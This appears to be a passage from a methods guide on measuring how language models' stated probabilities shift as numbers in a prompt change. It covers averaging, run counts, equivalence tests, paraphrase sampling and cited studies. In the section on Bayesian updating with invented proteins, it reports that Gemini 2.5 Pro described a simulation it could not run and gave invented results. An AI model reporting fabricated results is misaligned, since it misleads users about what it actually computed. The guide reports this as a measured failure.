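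Each model also converted numbers to phrases and back. It received a random number from 0 to 100 and supplied a fitting word or phrase. In a separate call, it received that phrase and gave a number for it. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would have given an average difference of 25 points, and four of the 19 models did worse.

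So even the best converter in the study is off by four to five points on average, almost as much as the smallest movement that *Hearsay or Fact?* treats as worth detecting. Words are also coarser than numbers, so "likely" could cover both 0.65 and 0.80, and the curve would be flat between them. Numbers are the better choice unless the tester wants to study the phrases themselves.

### One estimate or several

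Asking for the probability would be useless if rounding and crowding hid every change in the answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* offers the most detailed evidence on how much change remains visible. It uses 240 pairs of sentences, each made up of a photo caption (the premise) and a claim about the scene (the hypothesis). For each pair, human writers added two sentences, one meant to make the hypothesis more likely and the other less likely. The experiment changes a sentence rather than a number, but the measurement is the same as in a sweep with an expected direction.

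The model first gave the probability of the hypothesis from the premise alone. In separate calls, it gave the probability with each new sentence added. If p₀ is the first answer, and p_S and p_W are the answers after the strengthening and weakening sentences, the average movement in the expected direction is

s = ½[(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½(p_S − p_W)

The first answer cancels out. But if it was already 100%, the strengthening sentence can't raise the probability, so s is smaller than it would have been with a lower first answer.

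The experiment covered 15 configurations, each a model with its own settings and way of being called, and 23,400 planned answers. Two small models received all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations received 120. When asked for a single direct estimate, all 15 moved in the expected direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. However, new sentences left individual answers unchanged 16% to 29% of the time in the two small models, and 7% to 15% of the time in five configurations of larger ones. This may be because the old and new answers rounded to the same figure.

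Some apparent failures are defensible. In one item, someone is playing a blue guitar, and the hypothesis is that the person is practising before a concert. The sentence meant to strengthen this hypothesis puts the person on a stage. Qwen3.5-4B's stated probability fell from 95% to 10%, which is sensible if someone on a stage is already performing.

Each configuration also answered in a second format, with five probability estimates and a weight for each. The combined answer is the weighted mean,

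M = Σ w_k x_k / Σ w_k

where x_k is an estimate and w_k its weight. The table gives the results for seven configurations. "Endpoint answers" are those at or below 5% or at or above 95%.

| Configuration | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five weighted | Endpoint answers: one estimate | Endpoint answers: five weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
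| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 15.3 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 26.6 | 24.1 | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 28.3 | 24.6 | 32.3% | 23.3% |

Endpoint answers became rarer in all 15 configurations. Movement shrank by up to 13.7 points in 14 of them and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

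One item shows how averaging can shrink movement. A caption describes an older woman at a computer, and the weakening sentence puts her at a counter in an Apple store. In one of the Gemma models, the estimate with the highest weight fell from 75% to 15%. The model also gave substantial weight to estimates of 35% and 55%, so its weighted mean fell only from 49.6% to 32.5%. The plain average of its five estimates rose from 20% to 37%, when it should have fallen. Across 14 of the 15 configurations, the highest-weighted estimate moved most on average, then the weighted mean, then the plain average. This comparison was not one of the planned tests.

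A smaller trial with two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, suggests that assigning weights is partly responsible for the smaller movement. With one estimate, the average movement was 21.6 points for GPT-4o mini and 20.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. With five weighted estimates, it fell to 13.2 and 12.0. With five unweighted estimates, it was 18.7 and 18.3, although those estimates also lay closer together. Asking for the weighted estimates as a JSON object (a structured format for software), with no other text, cut GPT-4o mini's movement to 6.7 points.

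Nobody knows how far these answers should have moved, because the human annotations give only a direction. A smaller movement could therefore mean better judgement or a weaker response to everything. *Hearsay or Fact?* proposes comparing the formats on information that should not change the answer. In the inspection test, the price can serve as this information. If asking for five weighted estimates reduces the effect of sample size as much as it reduces any false effect of price, the format is only making the answers move less. Until someone shows that it does more than this for the model in question, one direct estimate is the safer main measure. Five estimates are a useful second test when direct answers are at the ends of the scale.

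Changing the phrase that introduces the information from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that" detectably reduced movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A sweep that states the defect rate as a fact in some prompts and as a supplier's claim in others would mix the effect of the number with the effect of the wording.

### Answering at once or after reasoning

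For everyday judgements, reasoning before answering seems to change the curve only a little. In the trial with the two older OpenAI models, average movement with two to four sentences of reasoning was close to that with a bare answer, at 19.7 and 21.2 points. Endpoint answers fell from 13% to 9% in one model and 18% to 11% in the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 1.7 points further at high reasoning effort than at low.

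The inspection claim is different because its probability can be calculated with a formula. A model that reasons before answering can calculate 1 − 0.99^50, so the sweep tests whether it finds the right formula and gets the arithmetic right. If reasoning is turned off and the prompt's last instruction is changed to "Reply with that line only", the sweep tests whether the model's immediate estimate changes with the number in the prompt. Both tests are reasonable, but their results should be plotted as separate curves.

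Reasoning can affect the stated probability only if it comes first. Petridis and colleagues asked for a number and a reason in one structured reply, with the number listed first. A model that follows that order and has no separate reasoning stage produces the number before any explanation. Asking for a reason made most models' answers more consistent from run to run, but it also produced some odd failures. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and rated "impossible" at 90%. In several runs, gpt-oss-20b ignored the phrase it was supposed to rate and estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

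### Reading the probability from the tokens

With an open model, the tester can read the probability of the token "True" instead of asking for a written number. This probability is continuous rather than rounded, but it changes with the text before the token.

Kim and Kang showed this shift in five open models on four sets of questions, making 20 combinations. They also checked whether it changes which measure looks better, token probabilities or stated probabilities. In one test, they measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities scored 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated probabilities scored 0.70, so either method could look better depending on the prompt. The intervals confirmed such a reversal in eight of the 20 combinations. Most of the change came from the instruction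 and little from the position of the answer.

A token-based sweep can still work if only the parameter changes. The tester should plot the results as a separate curve, because their level can't be compared with that of stated probabilities.

In the same study, stated probabilities had their own weakness, because they depended on how a correct answer was written. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers to be rated, confidence on one dataset was 0.114 higher for a question's standard correct answer than for another accepted form of it. Across all the datasets, confidence was only 0.056 higher for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one. Any name or label in a sweep's statement should therefore be spelled the same way in every prompt.

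### One conversation for each value

The tester should ask about each value of the parameter in a fresh conversation. If a model has just written 40% for 50 items, that figure is part of the input when it answers for 100 items, and may pull the new answer toward 40%. A shared conversation also reveals that only the sample size has changed, which is a strong hint that the sample size matters. Chat applications that remember earlier conversations can leak the same information, so the tester should switch memory off or call the model through its API.

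A drawback of separate conversations is that chance affects each answer separately. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, repeating the same direct question changed the answer by an average of 9.6 points in Qwen3 8B and 2.3 in GPT-6.1 Sol, so answers need to be averaged over repeats.

Asking about all five sample sizes in one prompt instead tests whether the model can put the cases in order when it sees them together. If its answers are flat across separate conversations but rise properly in a shared one, the model can use the sample size when the comparison makes it obvious, but fails to when it sees one case alone. Flat answers in both would suggest either that the model has a deeper problem or that the claim's probability doesn't depend on sample size.

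The right test depends on how people will use the model. Testing each question in a separate conversation matches an inspector who asks about one batch a day. If a manager will paste in five sampling plans and ask for a comparison, the tester should put the plans in the same conversation and shuffle them, so that a rising list of sample sizes doesn't suggest a rising list of answers. To test how the model revises an answer it has already given, the tester can ask about 50 items and then add, in the same conversation, that the inspector drew 100.

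### What to record

Small differences in set-up can change the results, and providers update their models. For every sweep, the tester should keep:

- The model version, with the exact name and date of the release, and the version of any software between the tester and the model. During preparations for *Hearsay or Fact?*, one such program updated itself in the middle of a run, and the run had to start again.
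- The reasoning setting, and whether the model could search the web or run code. With a code tool, the inspection claim becomes a one-line calculation.
- The temperature and any other sampling settings, or a note that the provider did not allow a choice.
- The exact prompt, including any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text). Kim and Kang note that the standard chat format for the Qwen2.5 models adds one by default.
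- The parsing rule, which is how software finds the probability in the reply. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, an early rule could read only 77% and 58% of the two small models' first replies, and a revised rule read 100% and 99%. A fallback that takes the first number between 0 and 1 is risky in a sweep, because it may pick up a defect rate of 0.01.
- Refusals and retries, counted separately for each value of the parameter, because missing answers at one end of the range can bend the curve. *Hearsay or Fact?* allowed one retry for an unreadable reply and then recorded the answer as missing. It also recalculated the results with every missing answer set to the value least favourable to the conclusion.

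## Repeating, averaging and measuring the response

A tester who runs each prompt several times needs rules for combining the answers and for deciding whether the stated probability rises, falls or stays flat as the number in the prompt increases.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this variation, but the answers often still differ. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an open Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

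The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the differences look random to them. When the laboratory switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

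Rounding changes the output only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's most likely token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first processing each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 points. At each of these, the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, so the top token was at most about 5% more likely than the second. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

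If a model gives "90%" and "95%" nearly equal probability, its answer can switch between them even at temperature 0. Models that reason before answering have more opportunities to diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in the reasoning can grow into different chains of thought, and that the output depends on the number and version of the GPUs as well as the batch size.

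Testers who run an open model themselves can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that accepts a random seed for each request, so that even runs above temperature 0 are repeatable, with an average slowdown of 34%. But a repeatable answer can still be unrepresentative. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that temperature 0 hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

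### Runs, wordings and parameter values

Answers in a sweep can differ because of chance, the wording or the parameter. To separate these, the tester varies one and holds the others fixed. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separated chance from wording by putting each question to a model with one wording and ten random seeds, then with 30 wordings at temperature 0, and calculating the standard deviation of each set of answers. The paper recorded the standard deviation as undefined when a set had fewer than two valid answers, because a model that refuses to answer would otherwise look perfectly stable.

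Running each of many wordings only once takes fewer runs than repeating each one, but it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used this design and therefore treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit, which may include some chance variation.

Published estimates of the noise between runs seem to disagree. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses, leaving about 4% between repeated calls. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which covers reasoning tasks, repeats account for about 1%. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) puts variation within a model at 10% to 34%.

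These percentages depend on how much the questions differ from one another, so they are a poor guide for a sweep. Suppose the average answers to different questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. If variation between runs accounts for 4% of the total variance, repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about 4 points. That much noise can hide a 5-point change if the tester makes only one run per value. The tester should measure the noise in percentage points on the prompts in the sweep.

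### How many runs

Take five invented answers to one prompt: 40, 40, 35, 40 and 45. Their mean is 40. The standard deviation describes the spread of individual answers:

s = √[Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1)] = √(50 / 4) = 3.5 points

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, is s / √n = 3.5 / √5 = 1.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point requires n = (s / 1)² = 12.5, or 13 runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

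A sweep depends on differences between means, which are less certain than the means themselves. The standard error of a difference is

√(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

With 13 runs at each of two values and a standard deviation of 3.5 points at both, this is 1.4 points.

The number of runs needed varies greatly between models. *Hearsay or Fact?* found that answers changed between repeats by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, these changes correspond to standard deviations of about 8.5 and 2.0 points. A standard error of 1 point would then take about 72 runs for Qwen3 8B and four or five for GPT-6.1 Sol. A small pilot of ten runs at two or three values of the parameter can show whether a model needs many runs or only a few.

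When all the answers agree, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which is too low. Suppose twenty runs all return 95%. If each run had a probability q of giving some other answer, the chance of seeing none in twenty runs would be (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives q = 0.139, so the model could still give another answer in up to about 14% of runs (95% confidence bound). *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for a manual check of 50 items that found no errors, and gets a bound of 5.8%.

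If the unseen answers were all 20%, the true average could be as low as 84.5%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The bound applies only to the settings tested, so twenty identical answers at temperature 0 are weak evidence about the spread at temperature 1.

### Mean, median or log-odds mean

The tester can combine runs by taking the mean, the median or the log-odds mean. For the log-odds mean, the tester converts each answer to log-odds, averages the results and converts back. For example, 0.90 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The average is 3.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.968. Here are three sets of invented answers:

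| Answers | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.968 |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | undefined |

The log-odds mean gives more weight to answers near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in odds. However, models often answer exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to replace 1.00 with a slightly lower number, but the choice of number affects the result. For answers of 0.90 and 1.00, replacing 1.00 with 0.995 gives a log-odds mean of 0.977, while replacing it with 0.9999 gives 0.997.

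It is safer to average the probabilities and then convert the mean to log-odds. In the example the mean is 0.95, which converts to 2.94. If every run returns 1.00, the mean has no finite log-odds and must be replaced. A reasonable replacement is half a step below the top of the scale, which is 0.995 for whole percentages. The tester should flag that point on the curve and repeat the analysis with a different replacement to see whether the conclusion changes.

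Whether forecasts are combined with the mean or the median seems to matter little for accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. On 498 questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, and the median of ten scored 0.1138. On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

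In a sweep, the median can stay the same even when the answers change, if the model uses only round numbers. If the share of runs at 95% rises from 60% to 80% and the rest stay at 90%, the median is 95% both times, while the mean rises from 93% to 94%. The mean is therefore the better main measure. A large gap between the mean and the median suggests outliers, and the tester should read those replies.

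### Averaging removes noise and leaves bias

Averaging over repeated runs does not remove a mistake that the model makes in every run. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) shows how much incoherence can remain after averaging.

They chose 50 dates in late 2025 and two stocks for each, making 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Combining the ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below −1" and "between −1 and 1". The model gave each event's probability to four decimal places, in a separate conversation for each event.

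For each set of 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. They prove that this profit also measures the distance to coherence:

profit = min over coherent sets q of max_i |q_i − p_i|

where p_i is the model's probability for event i. A profit of 0.20 means that no coherent set of probabilities comes within 20 percentage points of all the model's answers. At least one answer has to change by that much.

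Among the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 by coherence and only 32 by accuracy. The profits include some noise between runs because they calculated them from individual passes through the questions, with only one pass for 14 of the models.

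Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's answers over up to five passes before calculating the profit showed how much noise mattered. Averaging cannot make this measure worse on average, and here it improved coherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes and there was little noise to remove. By contrast, asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence.

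Miscounting may be one source of the bias. In the incoherent answers described earlier, the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 for both together. As fractions of the 60 days in the prompt, these are 24, 23 and 49 days, but the first two add up to 47. The model probably counted the days in each range and got at least one count wrong. If it makes the same mistake every time, averaging more runs won't remove the bias.

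Averaging helps more when the system is noisier. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about sets of logically related events. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of the correct order of their probabilities by 53%. For an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should sum to 1, averaging cut the mean squared error of the sum by 76%, from 0.0468 to 0.0112.

Those two figures make it possible to separate noise from bias. Let b² be the average squared bias and v the variance of one run's error. If the runs are independent, then

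b² + v = 0.0468 for one run
b² + v/10 = 0.0112 for the average of ten

Subtracting gives v = 0.0396 and b² = 0.0072, so noise made up about 85% of the original error. The remaining bias is typically √0.0072, or about 8.5 percentage points, and averaging more runs does not reduce it. For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the squared error fell only from 0.2237 to 0.1763. By the same calculation, noise made up less than a quarter of the original error for these sets, and the typical bias is about 41 points.

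Agreement between runs does not show that an answer is accurate either. *OracleProto* (2026) tested forecasting systems in 27 configurations and found that 10% to 20% of the questions received the same wrong answer in all three trials.

Some forecasting systems correct for bias after averaging. *AIA Forecaster* found that models hedge towards 0.5, so it multiplied the log-odds of the average forecast by √3. This moved the forecast away from 0.5 and improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A tester should measure the response curve before applying any such correction, because it would make every slope in log-odds 1.73 times as steep.

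### Four measures of a response curve

Suppose a model produces these invented averages in the inspection test at a 1% defect rate:

| Items drawn | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| Average stated probability | 2% | 12% | 35% | 30% | 90% |

The range is the highest average minus the lowest, here 90 − 2 = 88 points, compared with an expected 98. It is easy to understand, but it is never negative, so noise alone makes it larger. If a model's true curve were flat and each of five averages had a standard error of 1.6 points, the range would still average about 3.7 points.

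The slope describes how steeply the curve rises. Because the sample sizes are spread over several orders of magnitude, the tester sets x to the base-10 logarithm of the number of items and y to the log-odds of the average answer, then fits a straight line:

slope = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of x and y. The result is 2.09, so each tenfold increase in the sample multiplies the odds by about 8. The expected answers have a slope of 3.36, which multiplies the odds by about 29. The model's curve therefore rises about 62% as steeply as it should. A slope can miss a curve that rises and then falls by the same amount, so the tester should never report it alone.

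An order violation is a step in the wrong direction. Here one of the four steps is a violation, the fall from 35% to 30%. Yuan and colleagues also take the size of violations into account, by averaging the wrong-way movement over all the steps:

V = [1 / (m − 1)] Σ max(0, p_i − p_{i+1})

where m is the number of values and the probabilities should rise. In this case V = 5 / 4 = 1.25 points. Whether the fall is more than chance depends on the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points and 20 runs at each value, the difference has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a fall of 5 is very unlikely to be noise. With a single run at each value, the standard error is 5 points and the fall means little. On a truly flat curve, about half the steps will go the wrong way by chance.

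When a formula gives the expected curve, the tester can also average the absolute differences between the stated probabilities and the curve. Here the differences are 1.0, 2.4, 4.5, 33.4 and 9.3 points, with a mean of 10.1. About two-thirds of the total comes from the 100-item prompt, so the tester should read the replies to that prompt first.

### Testing whether a curve is flat

A common mistake is to find that a slope or difference is not statistically significant and report that the parameter has no effect. The test may simply have had too few runs. These invented results compare two values of a parameter, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs:

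| Runs at each value | Difference in means | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | −5.8 to 11.8 | −4.1 to 10.1 |
| 100 | 3 points | 1.3 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 | −0.9 to 1.9 |

With five runs, the 95% interval includes 0, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes a rise of 11 points, which would matter to anyone using the answers.

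In an *equivalence test*, the tester starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, say 5 points, and tries to rule that out in both directions. This takes two one-sided tests. For the 3-point difference with 100 runs, the standard error is 0.85. The first test compares the result with a true rise of 5 points, (3 − 5) / 0.85 = −2.4, and the second with a true fall of 5 points, (3 + 5) / 0.85 = 9.4. Both values are farther from zero than the 5% threshold of about 1.65, so the tester can conclude that the true difference is smaller than 5 points. Checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5 gives the same result.

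With 100 runs, the 3-point difference is both statistically significant and within the margin, so the parameter has a small effect. With five runs, the same difference fails both the significance test and the equivalence test, so the result is inconclusive. If the true difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 6, about 25 runs at each value give an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

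To call a curve of five values flat, the tester should require all ten pairs of values to pass. The margin also has to suit the claim. For rare or nearly certain events, it should be in log-odds, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% would pass with a margin of 5 percentage points.

### Sampling paraphrases

In *paraphrase sampling*, the tester writes several versions of the prompt with the same meaning and runs the whole sweep with each. This tests whether the curve depends on the prompt's wording, which repeated runs of one prompt can't show.

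The versions have to mean the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase benchmark questions and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A language model then checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second program checked that the two versions implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged the questions equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases. For a sweep, a script should also confirm that each paraphrase contains every number from the original, and a person should look for small changes such as "at least one" becoming "one".

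The prompt's layout should stay fixed, because changing it can affect answers more than rewording does. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave multiple-choice questions to four families of models at temperature 0 and measured the share of versions of a question that received the most common answer. This share averaged 0.91 across paraphrases and 0.41 when the order of the options changed.

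Different wordings are worth more than extra runs of one wording if the wording affects the answer. Messing gives a general formula for the variance of an average, and for a single claim and model it reduces to

variance = σ_w² / V + σ_r² / (V × R)

where V is the number of wordings, R the number of runs for each, σ_w the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r the standard deviation between runs. Suppose σ_w is 4 points and σ_r is 3.5. Twenty runs of one wording give a standard error of 4.1 points. Four runs of each of five wordings cost the same and give 2.0.

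If one wording raises every answer by 4 points, the whole curve moves up without changing shape, so the tester should calculate the change separately for each wording. In an invented example, doubling the parameter changes the average answer by 12, 9, 14, −2 and 10 points in five wordings. The mean change is 8.6 points, with a standard error of 2.8. With 20 runs per wording at each value, a tester who treated all the runs as independent and considered only the noise between them would get a standard error of 0.5, which is far too small.

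Messing found errors of this kind in real evaluations. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for wording, the choice of model and other sources of variation. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, so it isn't always the main problem. A pilot with three or four wordings can show whether more are worth adding.

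Averaging over wordings or questions can also hide changes that cancel out. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and found that paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but changed whether the answer was marked correct on as many as 23% of the questions. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when each question was given its most common result across all the wordings, but the two methods graded 16.5% of the questions differently.

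The same can happen between runs of a single prompt. Suppose a model correctly calculates the chance of at least one defective item in half its runs, but misreads the question in the other half and calculates the chance of exactly one. At a 1% defect rate, its answers for 100 items cluster at 63% and 37% and average 50%. For 500 items, they cluster at 99% and 3% and average 51%. The average is almost the same for both sample sizes, although every run used the sample size and no run gave an answer near 50%. A plot of the individual answers would show the two clusters and how they move.

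## Numbers that should change the probability

In some prompts, the numbers determine the correct probability, such as the defect rate and sample size in the inspection test. In others, such as a forecast with a deadline, they only rule out certain combinations of answers. Models that reason before answering now solve many problems of the first kind, but their forecasts can still contradict one another when a deadline or threshold changes.

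### Marbles and dice

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a story in which Tommy grabs a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. They stopped the story just before the marble's color and read off the probabilities of the next token. GPT-4o assigned 99.7% to red, although the chance of drawing red is 99/197, or just over 50%.

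One study tested twelve models on 165,000 marble prompts with different counts, colors and wordings. None did as well as a crude rule that always assigns a 70% probability to the more numerous color. The order of the colors affected some models' answers more than the counts did. When purple came before white, GPT-4o mini favored purple in all 100 prompts, whatever the numbers.

Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a rerun on models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, with 10,000 prompts per model. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, and GPT-4.1 mini nearly always favored the color that came first. Token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are available only with reasoning switched off, so the rerun could not test these models with reasoning on.

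GPT-5.2's behavior resembles the step that Yang and Zhang found when they asked models to reply "1" with a given probability. A model like this can distinguish 98 from 99, but uses the difference only to choose between the options. A low temperature alone doesn't explain the step, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve was still a step at the highest temperature setting. The requested percentage also overrode strong biases. Gemini favored "sun" over "moon" when the prompt asked for an even split, but never wrote "sun" when the prompt asked for it 49% of the time.

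Whether this is an error depends on how the model is used. If someone used it to simulate a thousand draws from the bag, almost all the marbles would be red. But the story calls for a color, not a probability, and red is the best single guess.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, found that a model's token probabilities can differ from the probabilities it describes in words. Told to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 answered "4" in all five runs, with an average token probability of 92%. In follow-up chats, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both described the correct distributions for such problems. Those chats were informal illustrations, but they show why the marble result can't substitute for a test of stated probabilities. To test those, the tester should ask how likely the marble is to be red. If the bag always holds 197 marbles and the number of red ones varies from 0 to 197,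 the stated probability should rise in a straight line from 0 to 1.

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on standard and counterintuitive probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when familiar problems were reworded to disguise them, and by up to 34% when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion.

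A sweep can check whether a model is solving a puzzle or remembering it. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the player may switch. Switching wins with probability 2/3. With N doors, if the host still opens only one and the player switches to one of the others at random, the probability is

p = (N − 1) / [N(N − 2)]

which gives 0.667 for three doors, 0.375 for four and 0.267 for five. A model that answers 2/3 every time has recognized the puzzle and ignored the number.

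### Updating on supplied probabilities

Many useful questions are about how far a new measurement should shift an existing estimate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models on this with invented proteins, so that the models cannot rely on remembered facts. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability, the distribution of its properties and the results of some experiments. This information determines the correct answer through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of the results for that protein and rescales the products to sum to 1.

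In one example, four proteins start at 0.25 each and an experiment returns a reading of −1.4657. Gemma 4 31B answered with and without reasoning:

| Protein | Likelihood of the reading | Exact answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
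| Cryovitin | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two. But it gave Xylocorein odds of less than 2 to 1 over Nebulase, when the reading supports odds of about 29 to 1.

Filbry and colleagues measured such gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the exact probability of protein i and q_i the model's. It is 0 for a perfect answer and about 0.32 for the answer without reasoning. It grows very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that is still possible.

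The main test used five invented worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models moved far from the exact answer after a few experiments. The models used their estimates to choose the next experiment, so the errors affected those choices too. On average, they ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did.

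Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model reached its reasoning limit. Models also tended to recheck a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

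A harder version had no formula for the likelihoods, so the exact answer required simulation. Without a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly responded that simulation was needed, but it described one it could not run and reported invented results. It gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the prompt prohibited simulation, it gave exactly 0 to that protein and to another whose correct probability was 0.162. A zero is especially harmful in a series of updates because multiplying it by any later likelihood still gives zero. With Python available, all four of Gemini's answers were within 0.015 of the correct ones.

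Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions to identify an animal. The game has no given probabilities to check against, so the researchers compared each model's overall estimates with those implied by its own answers about single animals and questions. Reasoning again helped a lot, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Three reasoning models guessed animals about as well when they did the whole update themselves as when outside software did it.

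The protein problem is easy to turn into a sweep, although these experiments were not sweeps. If the reading changes from −1.4657 to 0, the exact probability of Xylocorein falls from 0.967 to 0.12, and Cryovitin's rises from almost 0 to 0.77. A tester can calculate the whole expected curve and run the sweep with reasoning on and off.

### Numbers in factual claims

Outside textbook problems, the relevant number is often in a document. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty changed the numbers in claims from fact-checking sites but left the evidence as it was. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, had to judge each claim true or false. This table gives the share of correct verdicts for claims that were originally true. The correct verdict is "true" in the first two columns and "false" in the last two.

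| Model | Original claim | Same number in words | Number raised 10%, in words | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 86% | 69% | 91% |
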